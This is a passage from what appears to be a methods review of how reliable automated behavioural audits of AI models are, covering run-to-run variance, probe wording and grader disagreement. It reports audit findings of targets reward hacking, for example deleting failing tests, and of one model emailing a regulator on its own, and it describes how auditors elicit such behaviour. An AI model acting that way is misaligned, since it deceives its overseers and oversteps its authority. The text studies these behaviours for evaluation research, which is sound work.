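Machine-learning researchers have long known that identical procedures can give different results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study that fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and found substantial differences. Coding agents are a useful comparison for audits because no second model plays a user and automated tests decide whether the agent succeeded, so neither an auditor nor a model grader can add variation.

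Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined each model with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation of the success rate was 1.5 points, which for 500 tasks implies an average within-task variance of about 0.11, close to the figure from the sycophancy study.

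Agents also differed in how consistently they solved the same tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. An audit that reports whether a target *ever* misbehaved will likewise find more misbehavior with more runs, even if the target stays the same.

*Temperature* controls how much a model's word choice depends on chance. At temperature 0, the model always takes the highest-weighted candidate, so in theory it should produce the same text each time. In the coding study, setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and agent program, and raised it in four.

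It did delay the first difference. For one model, the median position of the first differing token (a word or part of a word) moved from 5 to 56, which was still very early in the run. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

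The candidate weights themselves can vary slightly between runs, because computers round numbers during a calculation and the order of addition can therefore affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the computer rounds each sum down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The candidate weights come from a very large number of such sums. A provider's server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size and type of hardware can change the order of the calculations. If two candidates are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes first, and the model then continues a different text.

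A fixed random seed does not solve this. It repeats the random draws, but the model applies them to slightly different token probabilities. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models on their own servers and those results varied too, so the problem is not limited to models that a provider hosts. Tools can add more variation, for example through differences in timing.

Temperature 0 can also change what an audit measures. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at 0. If the model normally runs at a higher temperature for users, an audit at 0 may describe behavior they will not see.

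### How differences grow during a conversation

Small differences between runs have more chances to affect the result when a conversation has many turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the same tasks many times and measured the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on a scale of 0 to 100. When GPT-4o received the whole task in one message, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the gap from 17.8 to 2.8. When a simulated user revealed the task piece by piece, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8. It stayed around 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and their gaps may differ in size. But the contrast shows why an auditor should not judge the repeatability of a conversation from single-question tests.

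Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), of the marketing firm Unusual, measured the growth turn by turn in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. They used about 37,000 runs to examine which brands AI assistants recommend. Most of the study used single questions, but an extension added 750 four-turn dialogues between GPT-5.4-mini and a simulated buyer.

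For ten prompts with 15 reruns each, they compared the websites that the model retrieved in different runs. Their measure of overlap was the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on either:

| Turn | Overlap between reruns | Shared sites if each run retrieved ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.387 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.187 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.093 | 1.7 |

In later turns, the buyer tended to ask about brands the model had already named. When the first answers in two runs named different brands, the follow-up questions and searches also differed, and by the third turn the runs had little in common.

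Jack and colleagues contrast the dialogues' average overlap of 0.263 with 0.50 to 0.61 for single questions. That comparison is less reliable because the single-question figures appear to measure shared brand recommendations rather than shared websites. The decline within the dialogues doesn't have this problem, but it comes from only ten prompts and one target. The averages were again much steadier than the individual conversations, with a leading brand appearing in 3.7% of single-question runs and 3.4% of dialogues.

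### The share of variance that comes from the run

In the three targets' sycophancy results, the total variance of a single verdict was about 0.24. Variation between reruns was 0.145, or about 60% of the total. The other 40% comes from scenarios that are consistently harder or easier for that target. This share is the *intraclass correlation*, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses to measure how consistent AI agents are over repeated trials of the same question. Because it is below 50% here, the verdict from one run reflects variation between reruns more than how the target usually handles the scenario.

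Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, could also separate out the grader. In their benchmark, simulated callers phone AI voice agents with requests such as changing a flight. They ran each scenario five times and, for four systems, had a model grade each conversation three times. They then estimated the variance components for each system with restricted maximum likelihood. The ranges below cover the four systems:

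| Measure | Scenario | Run | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to policy and facts | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Progress of the conversation | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Task completion | 33–47% | 53–67% | No model grader |

Runs were the largest source of variance in every case except the faithfulness of GPT-Realtime-1.5, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% and runs for 40.4%. Task completion is a pass/fail result, like the sycophancy verdict, and its run share is close to the 60% in the sycophancy study. These percentages describe variation within one system's scores and exclude differences between systems.

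Bogavelli and colleagues interpret the run component as real randomness in the voice agent's behavior, but the caller is also a model whose choices vary. They tried to limit this variation by giving the caller detailed decision rules and repeating any call in which it strayed from its goal or misspoke, which happened in 12.0% of trials. This should reduce the caller's contribution to the variance between runs, but they did not estimate how much remains. Petri's auditor has much more freedom than this caller, so its contribution could be larger.

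The grader's share of the variance can be substantial. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, repeated complete runs three times and separately regraded fixed transcripts three times. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points across complete runs and 0.95 across regradings. For Kimi 2.6, it was 0.70 and 0.79. Complete runs include a new grading each time, so their true variance cannot be lower than the variance from grading alone. Kimi's lower figure for complete runs therefore shows that a standard deviation estimated from three repetitions is imprecise.

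### Separating early chance from late chance

Plain reruns cannot separate the random seed from the conversation path, because the random draws in the early messages create the path that later messages follow. An experiment can, however, fix the conversation up to a certain turn and measure how much the score still varies. Let Y be the score of a run for one target and one scenario, and let H be the opening, meaning every message up to the chosen turn. The law of total variance states:

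Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | H)] + Var(E[Y | H])

The term E[Var(Y | H)] is the average variance in score among runs that share an opening, which comes from chance later in the conversation and from grading. The term Var(E[Y | H]) is the variance in average score across openings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same law of total variance to fixed questions to separate differences between questions from differences between a model's answers to the same question.

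Suppose half the runs of the café scenario open warmly and half open with the missing rent. After a warm opening, the scores average 6 with a variance of 3. After a rent opening, they average 2 with a variance of 1. The average variance within openings is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The overall mean is 4, so the variance between openings is ((6 − 4)² + (2 − 4)²) / 2 = 4. The total variance is 6, and the opening accounts for two-thirds of it.

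*Replaying* one recorded opening many times measures only the variance within that opening. An auditor who replayed the warm opening would find a variance of 3 and miss the lower scores that follow the question about rent. *Branching* starts from several openings and continues each one several times. If each opening has M continuations, the expected variance of the opening averages is the variance between openings plus 1/M times the average variance within an opening. With four continuations in the café example, that is 4 + 2/4 = 4.5. Subtracting the 0.5 leaves the variance between openings.

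An auditor can repeat this at later turns to see where the variation arises. The figures below extend the invented café example:

| What the experiment holds fixed | Remaining variance | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario only | 6.0 | – |
| Everything through the target's first reply | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Everything except the target's last reply | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| The whole transcript | 0.5 | 0.4 |

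The 0.4 in the last row is variation from random sampling in a single reply, with the rest of the path fixed. The remaining 0.5 comes from the grader. Branching after every message would also show how much variation comes from the auditor's messages and how much from the target's, and it would do so more directly than asking a model which speaker caused two transcripts to diverge.

Sorting finished runs by what happened in them is a poor substitute for branching runs from the same message. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that in studies where people talk to an AI, both sides produce the conversation, so comparing two paths also compares the people who helped create them. In an audit, long and friendly conversations might receive high sycophancy scores because friendliness weakens the target's judgment, or because a target that has already given in keeps the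 conversation friendly. Branches from the same message share everything that came before it, so earlier events cannot explain the differences between them.

Branching is useful for diagnosing variation but poor for estimating a target's average score. In the café example, the average of twelve complete runs has an error variance of 6/12 = 0.5. Three openings with four continuations each also give twelve scores, but the error variance of their average is 4/3 + 2/12 = 1.5 because only three openings are independent. Continuations are more useful for studying one particular opening. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) shows this for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Sampling more continuations from a given context reduces the noise in its estimated value roughly in proportion to their number, but sampling more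 contexts cannot remove that noise.

A valid branch must restore everything that could affect the rest of the conversation, including the auditor's memory and the state of any simulated tools. Petri's rollback leaves the discarded messages in the auditor's memory, so its branches are not independent continuations.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) introduces DIVERT, a system that has most of the necessary components. DIVERT tests customer-service agents and saves the complete state before every user message, including the simulated user's context, the tools and the random seed. A model then picks a turn where a different user message could change the outcome. The system generates three alternative messages, chooses the one least similar to the original and continues the conversation from there. On airline tasks, adding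 eight branches to two full runs per task raised the failures found per 100,000 tokens from 15.0 to 19.7.

DIVERT deliberately changes the user's message and looks for turns where the change will matter, so the spread of its results does not estimate ordinary rerun variation. An evaluator could estimate that variation by choosing the turns in advance, restoring the saved state, and letting both models continue with new random draws. No known study uses replay or branching to divide the rerun variance of a behavioral audit into components.

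## Changing the probe: wording, context and the auditor's instructions

Reruns cannot show how much a score depends on the probe, because they leave it unchanged. Researchers have therefore varied the probe by rewording questions, placing the same question inside a different task, and giving the auditor extra material.

### A codebase, a set of transcripts and an abstract

Slater and colleagues used Petri to audit coding agents for harmful compliance (building something harmful because the request looked like ordinary work), reward hacking (making a project's checks pass without doing the work) and sycophancy (endorsing a defective code change under pressure). The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Three other models graded each transcript, and the researchers averaged their scores.

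In the baseline condition, the auditor had only Petri's standard instructions and a short brief. In the second condition, it could also browse a real open-source codebase. In the third, it could read transcripts of the target taking a published benchmark on a related behavior, along with the benchmark's abstract. The brief described the behavior and the setting in the same words every time. Each combination had 20 runs, except one that had 18. These are the mean scores for two of the behaviors:

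| Auditor → target | Reward hacking: baseline | Codebase | Transcripts | Sycophancy: baseline | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 → DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 → Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Grok → DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Grok → Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The published intervals around these means imply that the variance between the three conditions was 1.6 to 5.8 times the variance between reruns for reward hacking, depending on the pair, and at most 0.4 times for sycophancy.

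Slater and colleagues analyzed the scores with an ordinal model, in which boundaries θ₁, θ₂ and so on divide an underlying scale of misbehavior into the observed scores:

P(score ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_k − η))

η = resource effect + pair effect + resource-by-pair effect

A larger η makes high scores more likely. Raising e to the power of a resource effect gives an *odds ratio*, the factor by which the resource multiplies the odds of exceeding any given score. The model assumes this factor is the same at every score.

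Without the resource-by-pair effect, the odds ratio for reward hacking was 0.28 for the codebase and 24.7 for the transcripts. If a baseline run had an even chance of scoring above 5, that chance would fall to 22% with the codebase and rise to 96% with the transcripts.

Neither resource had a consistent effect on harmful compliance (p = 0.055) or sycophancy (p = 0.095), but letting the effect of each resource vary by pair improved the statistical model's fit for all three behaviors. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score and raised Grok's. An outside auditor using GPT-5.6 would have ranked DeepSeek as more sycophantic than Grok without the codebase and less sycophantic with it. The codebase changed the gap between the two by about 3.2 points (95% interval roughly 1.3 to 5.2).

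That reversal stands out partly because it is the most striking of many comparisons. Outside reward hacking, five of the twelve pair-level comparisons with the baseline reached p < 0.05. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, but none of the five had a p-value below 0.02, and Slater and colleagues treat them as descriptive. The harmful-compliance results cover only the two pairs with Grok as the auditor, because GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked its calls as a possible cybersecurity risk, though only when it did not have the codebase.

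The transcripts may have contributed little to the rise in reward hacking. In a follow-up, the auditor received the abstract of the benchmark, ImpossibleBench, but no transcripts, and most of the rise remained, although transcripts still seemed to help somewhat when Grok was the target. The abstract explains how to make a coding task impossible by having the tests contradict the written specification, and mentions that an agent may delete failing tests. An auditor could use this to tempt a target without knowing anything about that particular model. The sycophancy benchmark offered less to copy because it asked factual questions and then "Are you sure?", which is very different from reviewing code.

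Slater and colleagues also repeated the reward-hacking experiment with five scenarios that Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger had written for a study of audit realism. These scenarios define the same behavior in different terms. The transcripts no longer raised the scores, and a library of codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, so the effect of the transcripts depended on the brief used with them.

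It is unclear why a codebase lowers the scores. The codebase may confine the auditor to situations where cheating is less tempting, or targets may cheat less when the work looks real. In the two pairs where the single codebase clearly reduced reward hacking, it also raised the graders' realism ratings, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5. That increase fits either explanation. In the two pairs with GPT-5.6 as the auditor, baseline scores were already so low that the codebase could hardly reduce them.

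### Five ways of asking about a preference

Studies of what AI models prefer have changed the probe more drastically, by putting the same subject into entirely different formats. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. He used five *instruments*, or methods of asking:

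- a forced choice between two described situations;
- a series of offers with a rising cost in numbers, to find where the model stops accepting;
- the same kind of series with the cost in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another;
- a request that the model predict a choice it is about to make.

Each model answered about each outcome through each instrument five times, in single-turn prompts. The object of measurement was a model's profile, meaning how it ranks the 15 outcomes relative to other models' rankings. Two variance components matter here. The model-by-outcome component, σ²(mo), is the part of the profile that stays the same across instruments. The three-way component, σ²(mio), is the part that changes with the instrument. Hung's *dependence ratio* compares them:

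dependence ratio = σ²(mio) / (σ²(mo) + σ²(mio)) = 0.196 / (0.028 + 0.196) = 0.876

Stable, model-specific variance made up only about 21% of the total variance, and 87.6% of that stable variance depended on the instrument. Estimation error alone can make this share greater than zero. Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instruments had no effect, and the share averaged 27.8% and exceeded 36.5% in only 5% of them.

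The generalizability coefficient follows from the same components and a residual of 0.328. With five instruments and five repetitions:

0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.35

The coefficient is 0.05 with one instrument and one repetition. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten would raise it from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

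That projection assumes that new instruments would resemble independent draws from the same population as the first five, but some of those five produced similar rankings. Average rankings from the forced choice and the self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two cost series at 0.86. The forced-choice rankings correlated with those from the two cost series at only 0.01 and −0.29. Another variation on forced choice would therefore add little new information. The estimates also cover only five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many answers that Hung could not score.

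The coefficient varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.89 for human oversight, so the differences among the five models were mostly consistent across instruments. It was zero for weight deletion, memory between conversations and two other outcomes.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar pattern in safety testing. It tested every combination of five models, four safety benchmarks and four *scaffolds*, the programs that connect a model to its task. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the variance, so which model looked safest depended heavily on the benchmark. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, but with only five models, its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

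### Small effects of rewording

Hung kept the wording within each instrument constant, so his results do not show how much wording alone matters. In single-turn tests that varied the wording, the effect was usually small. Messing found that it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The 2.7% mentioned earlier came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

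Neither figure applies directly to an audit. Both are shares of the variance in a benchmark score averaged over many items and several wordings, so they understate how much wording can affect one answer. On AILuminate, Messing reworded the graders' instructions and left the tested models' responses unchanged. Even then, the interaction between wording and grader accounted for 12.4% of the variance, far more than wording alone. The MMLU result is closer to changing an audit's probe, because the tested models received the reworded prompts. Their accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

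Several studies have compared rewording with a larger change in the same experiment. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two conflicting personas, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, and told them to follow both. They classified how each response dealt with the conflict, for example by taking one side or by compromising. They compared prompts using the *total variation distance*, which is the smallest share of responses that would have to change category for two sets of results to match. The average distance was 0.032 across four paraphrases of one prompt and 0.283, almost nine times as large, across three ways of framing the two personas.

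In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of countries on traits such as "more interesting culture", either with no writing task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing produced a statistically significant change in 10% of the comparisons, and changing the writing task did so in 37%. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5% would be expected by chance. All five models shifted toward countries of the Global South in video scripts and toward the Global North when they had no writing task. The results without a task were therefore not a neutral average of the others, and an auditor should not assume that a bare prompt will produce such an average.

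A deliberate change to a probe can also have a similar effect across different wordings. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how strongly the framing of a task affected manipulation by models, using three wordings of each framing. The slopes for the three wordings were 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 in a bargaining task and 0.034, 0.031 and 0.029 in a sales task. The slopes differed much more between tasks than between wordings, and the models ranked in the same order under every wording.

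### Does context change what the audit measures?

These results may arise because added context changes the *construct*, the trait or behavior the test is supposed to measure, while a paraphrase does not. Alternatively, context may only make the same test harder or easier. In that case, all targets' scores should move in the same direction, and the targets should mostly keep their ranking. If the construct changes, scores can move in opposite directions, because a target that behaves well when given one kind of incentive to misbehave may not when given another.

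Reward hacking scores rose in all four pairs with the benchmark material, which fits the second explanation. The sycophancy reversal under GPT-5.6 fits the first. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* provides better evidence because it also examined what had changed in the conversations. The scenarios stayed the same, but the auditor revised each message until it looked more like real use. Scores for concerning behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5.

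In the original audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, after it found documented wrongdoing and could not reach a human. The more realistic audits did not create that situation. They placed harmful requests inside routine work or built them up gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with these more often. The two versions therefore tested different behaviors, even though they used the same briefs. Some of the realistic audits drifted from their briefs, especially with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's score also fell in the audits that stayed on topic.

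The explanation therefore holds only if "context" means the situation the target encounters. An edit that changes this situation may have a large effect even if it is minor, while extra text that doesn't change it may have none. Messing tested a fifth wording for MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses ran on until they were cut off, and counting those as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

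A direct comparison of the sizes of wording and context effects would present each paraphrase of a request in every context. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, designed such a test for single prompts. They wrote two paraphrases of each request and presented each one in three contexts: as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user and as a standalone request. In a pilot with 20 requests, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59% of the time in the evaluation context, 55% in the live context and 48% in the standalone context. Three other models refused more in the live context than in the evaluation context, although this difference between models largely disappeared when a second grader scored the responses. Burnat and Davidson left the comparison between context and paraphrase effects for a larger study. No known study has made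 that comparison in multi-turn audits.

Multi-turn audits might be more sensitive to wording, because small early differences can grow. But wording has an effect of its own only if it changes how often each kind of conversation occurs. If both wordings of the café brief lead to the same mix of conversations about rent and pastries, the differences between individual runs belong to the run component.

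### When two wordings belong to the same audit

Two wordings count as draws from one population if they are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any scores, the evaluator would accept either as a basis for the same claim and has no reason to expect either to produce a higher score. Their scores can still differ, and the audit should estimate this difference, which is the wording error.

For benchmarks, Messing requires all wordings to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Kishore calls a paraphrase that adds a scoring criterion "a different instrument, not a different prompt". An audit needs a longer list because the auditor writes most of what the target reads. The wordings should also give the auditor the same resources, the same amount of pressure to apply and the same information about how to elicit the behavior. Applied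 to the café scenario, this gives:

| Change to the audit | What it alters | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| "See whether the target endorses the plan" becomes "Find out if the target will back the plan" | Phrasing only | Another wording of the same scenario |
| The café becomes a bookshop with the same gap in its figures | The situation, but not the behavior or the pressure | Another scenario from the same pool |
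| The brief adds "Keep pressing until the target agrees" | The pressure on the target | A different audit |
| The auditor also receives a paper on how models come to flatter users | The auditor's knowledge of how to elicit the behavior | A different audit |
| The grader also counts excessive praise as sycophancy | The definition of the behavior | A different audit |

Results from different audit set-ups should normally be reported separately. Grok's reward-hacking scores with Grok as the auditor were 4.8, 1.3 and 9.1 in three conditions, and their average of 5.1 describes none of them. An average makes sense only if the claim covers a range of set-ups, in which case the set-up is a random facet and its variance counts as error.

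The evaluator should decide which wordings are equivalent before seeing the scores, since dropping wordings whose scores disagree would make any audit look reliable. Kishore recommends having two experts confirm equivalence. Burnat and Davidson plan to use three annotators who cannot see how each request is framed. Their criteria for rejecting a paraphrase include a shift in scope or intended audience. Kishore also warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the error they are meant to reveal, and suggests using six to ten that differ in ways irrelevant to the trait.

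The scenarios in the realism study show how easily a rephrasing can change more than intended. One of its 12 coding scenarios asks the auditor to investigate the target's existing tendencies with "some debugging task". The rephrased version asks for a task where shortcuts "might be tempting", which could lead the auditor to build in more temptation. Another scenario asks the auditor to watch for the target trying to copy itself out of its environment, and the rephrased version adds "or otherwise acts on that information". The study reports results for all 24 scenarios together and doesn't estimate the effect of rephrasing separately.

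Estimating that effect requires several runs of each wording. Suppose an evaluator has two wordings of each of many scenarios and runs each wording n times on one target. Let D be the difference between a scenario's two average scores, σ²(w) the variance due to wording, and σ²(r) the variance between runs, including grading error. Then:

average of D² = 2σ²(w) + 2σ²(r)/n

If σ²(r) is 1.1, n is 10 and D² averages 0.42, then σ²(w) is 0.21 − 0.11 = 0.10. With one run of each wording, the same σ²(w) would give an average D² of 2.4, of which 2.2 would come from rerun variation. The realism study had 720 audits, one for each combination of 24 scenarios, six methods and five targets. The difference between any one scenario and its rephrased version would therefore be mostly rerun variation unless rephrasing had a large effect.

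## Regrading the same transcripts: how much depends on the grader

Reruns and changed probes both produce new conversations, so their scores reflect differences in both the conversation and the grading. Regrading a stored transcript isolates the differences in grading, because the target, the probe and the conversation path are fixed. In the earlier model of a score as a sum of effects, *m*, *p*, *mp* and *r* keep the same values, and only the terms that involve the grader can differ.

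### Three kinds of grader variation

One grader may be harsher than another on everything. Two graders may also disagree about particular transcripts, perhaps because one treats the café owner's letter to the bank as ordinary writing help. And a grader may be inconsistent, giving the same transcript a 5 today and a 6 tomorrow. To separate these effects, an evaluator needs at least two graders who each score the same transcripts at least twice.

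Suppose grader A's scores for five transcripts exceed grader B's by 2, 1, −1, 3 and 0 points. The average, 1 point, is the difference in harshness. The differences have a variance of 2.5 around that average, and if both graders contribute equally, each accounts for 1.25. Both graders then score the transcripts again, and the squared difference between a grader's two scores for the same transcript averages 0.5. Half of that, 0.25, is the variance from self-inconsistency. The remaining 1.00 of each grader's 1.25 comes from disagreement about particular transcripts.

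Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had models from seven developers score 1,946 transcripts of companies' earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and integrity. Averaged across the measures, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, and 33.4% came from general differences between models. The remaining 32.2% came from models' reactions to particular transcripts, including any inconsistency in a model's own scoring. The agreed share was 74% for sentiment but 13% for integrity, so a panel of models that agrees on one measure may not agree on another.

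### Single verdicts and average scores

AILuminate tests whether a model's response is unsafe in any of 12 hazard categories. Messing had three graders judge 141 stored responses from four models, using several wordings of the grading instructions. General differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement about particular items added 16.7%. Including the earlier 12.4% from the interaction between grader and wording, the graders' share was 73%. This share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever grader Messing dropped, so no single grader was responsible for it.

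These are shares of the variance in an *average* over 141 items, where disagreements about individual items largely cancel. Messing's formula therefore divides the grader–item component, but not the general component, by 141. For a single verdict, without that division, the grader–item component is about 54 times the general one. Whether a grader flags one response therefore depends mostly on how it reads that response, and its general strictness matters more for the benchmark's overall score.

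Self-inconsistency was negligible on average but varied by subject. Its variance was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. For yes/no verdicts, the chance that two gradings disagree is twice the variance, so repeated gradings would disagree 0.2% and 6.6% of the time, respectively. The analysis has no term for a grader being harsher on one target than on others, so it cannot show how much the choice of grader would change a ranking of the four models.

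Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, analyzed each target separately. Five models served as both targets and graders on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, while MindEval has 50 scenarios in which the target holds a ten-turn therapy session with a simulated patient. The table gives the range of each variance component across the five targets:

| Source | MT-Bench (scores 1–10) | MindEval (scores 1–5) |
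|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.393–1.530 | 0.005–0.034 |
| Run | 0–0.266 | 0.002–0.100 |
| Grader | 0.339–0.947 | 0.132–0.523 |
| Residual | 0.564–1.486 | 0.061–0.207 |

The grader's share of the variance again depends on whether the score is an average. For Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, differences between graders made up 18% of the variance of a single score. When one grader scored one response to each of the 80 questions, those differences made up 95% of the variance of the average score.

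Differences between runs contributed little to the variance in MindEval scores, although they were the largest source of variance in the sycophancy audits described earlier. Zhu and colleagues suggest that random differences average out over a long session. These differences did not average out in the sycophancy audits, possibly because Pulipaka and colleagues score each conversation by its worst turn, so a single lapse can decide the result.

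On MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on which of the five graders was used, and Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first under its own grading although the panel ranked it last. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew one grader at random, its top model differed from the panel's about half the time, whether it graded 5 or 50 responses per question. Messing found a related problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals based on one grader and one wording contained the panel's average only 78% of the time, because the intervals narrowed around that grader's own average.

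### Why rotating graders works

An evaluator can remove these offsets without grading any transcript twice. Suppose there are n transcripts, one from each scenario, and K graders with offsets γ₁ to γ_K from the panel's average for a given target, so the offsets sum to zero.

If grader k scores everything, the target's average is off by γ_k however large n is. Drawing a grader at random for each transcript turns this bias into random error with variance σ²(γ)/n, where σ²(γ) is the average squared offset. If the graders instead take turns, each scores n/K transcripts, and the error from their offsets is:

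(n/K) × (γ₁ + … + γ_K) / n = 0

For example, suppose three graders with offsets of +0.9, −0.2 and −0.7 take turns scoring 12 transcripts. Each scores four, so the offsets cancel exactly in the average score. Random assignment would leave an error in that average with a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. If a thirteenth transcript went to the first grader, the rotation would leave an error of 0.9/13, or about 0.07 points. Shuffling the scenarios first guards against a regular pattern in their order that could give one grader all the finance cases.

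Having every grader score every transcript also cancels the offsets, but it takes K times as many gradings. Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on MT-Bench with five gradings per question, enough to grade either five responses once each or one response five times. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single grader, 33% with random assignment, 27% with all five graders on one response and 20% with rotation. On MindEval, it differed in 20% of trials with a single grader and in none with the other three methods.

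This comparison counts only the cost of grading. A long audit conversation may cost much more to generate than to grade, which strengthens the case for grading each transcript more than once. Rotating graders also leaves noise from their disagreements about particular transcripts, although averaging over more transcripts reduces it.

Rotation also does not remove a grader's bias toward its own model. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every other target below the panel's average and itself 0.41 points above it. Because its grade counts for a fifth of that average, including it raises Claude's result by about 0.1 points compared with using only the other four graders. An evaluator cannot correct for a grader's harshness by subtracting an offset measured on another task, because harshness varies by task. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

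### When fresh responses add more variation

Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, found much less variation from regrading. They asked three AI products 120 questions about business documents. Experts had broken the reference answers into 5,414 claims, and three grading models voted on whether each response contained each claim. Shaik and colleagues collected three fresh sets of responses from every product and graded each set three times:

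| Product | Standard deviation across fresh responses | Standard deviation across regradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 points | 0.15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |

Measured as variance, fresh responses added roughly three to nine times as much as regrading.

The result differs from AILuminate's mainly because the same panel graded every time, so the experiment measured the panel's inconsistency with itself and not the effect of changing graders. That effect was large here too. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%, so replacing one grader with another could move a score by more than 20 points.

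The rubric and the panel also kept the regrading figure low. Deciding whether a response contains one specific claim leaves less room for interpretation than deciding how deceptive a whole conversation was. If one grader changes its verdict, the other two can outvote it, and the remaining changes partly cancel out over thousands of claims. Independent changes to about 2.4% of the panel's verdicts would produce a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Changes have far less opportunity to cancel out in an audit that gives each of 50 transcripts a single score.

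However, explicit rules do not guarantee agreement. For one of their measures, Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models to count specific details, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide the count by the length of the text. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.23 on this measure and 0.85 on sentiment, which had no counting rule. Counting details in a text of about 3,900 words requires many small decisions, whereas the Office graders made one at a time.

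### Similar totals, different verdicts

Two graders can report nearly the same rate of misbehavior while flagging different transcripts. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) shows how this happens in a wargame. Scripted players propose actions and state their odds of success, an adjudicator sets a difficulty for each action, and a die roll decides the outcome. Epstein kept 378 proposals and their die rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator.

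Under the rulebook, 271 actions succeeded, compared with 279 under a panel of four models. The panel changed 40 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so an auditor who compared only the totals would miss most of the changes. These changes matter when people investigate the flagged cases or draw a conclusion from a few of them. One published finding from the wargame depended on 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often it appeared.

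Epstein also had the same models rule again on the same proposals:

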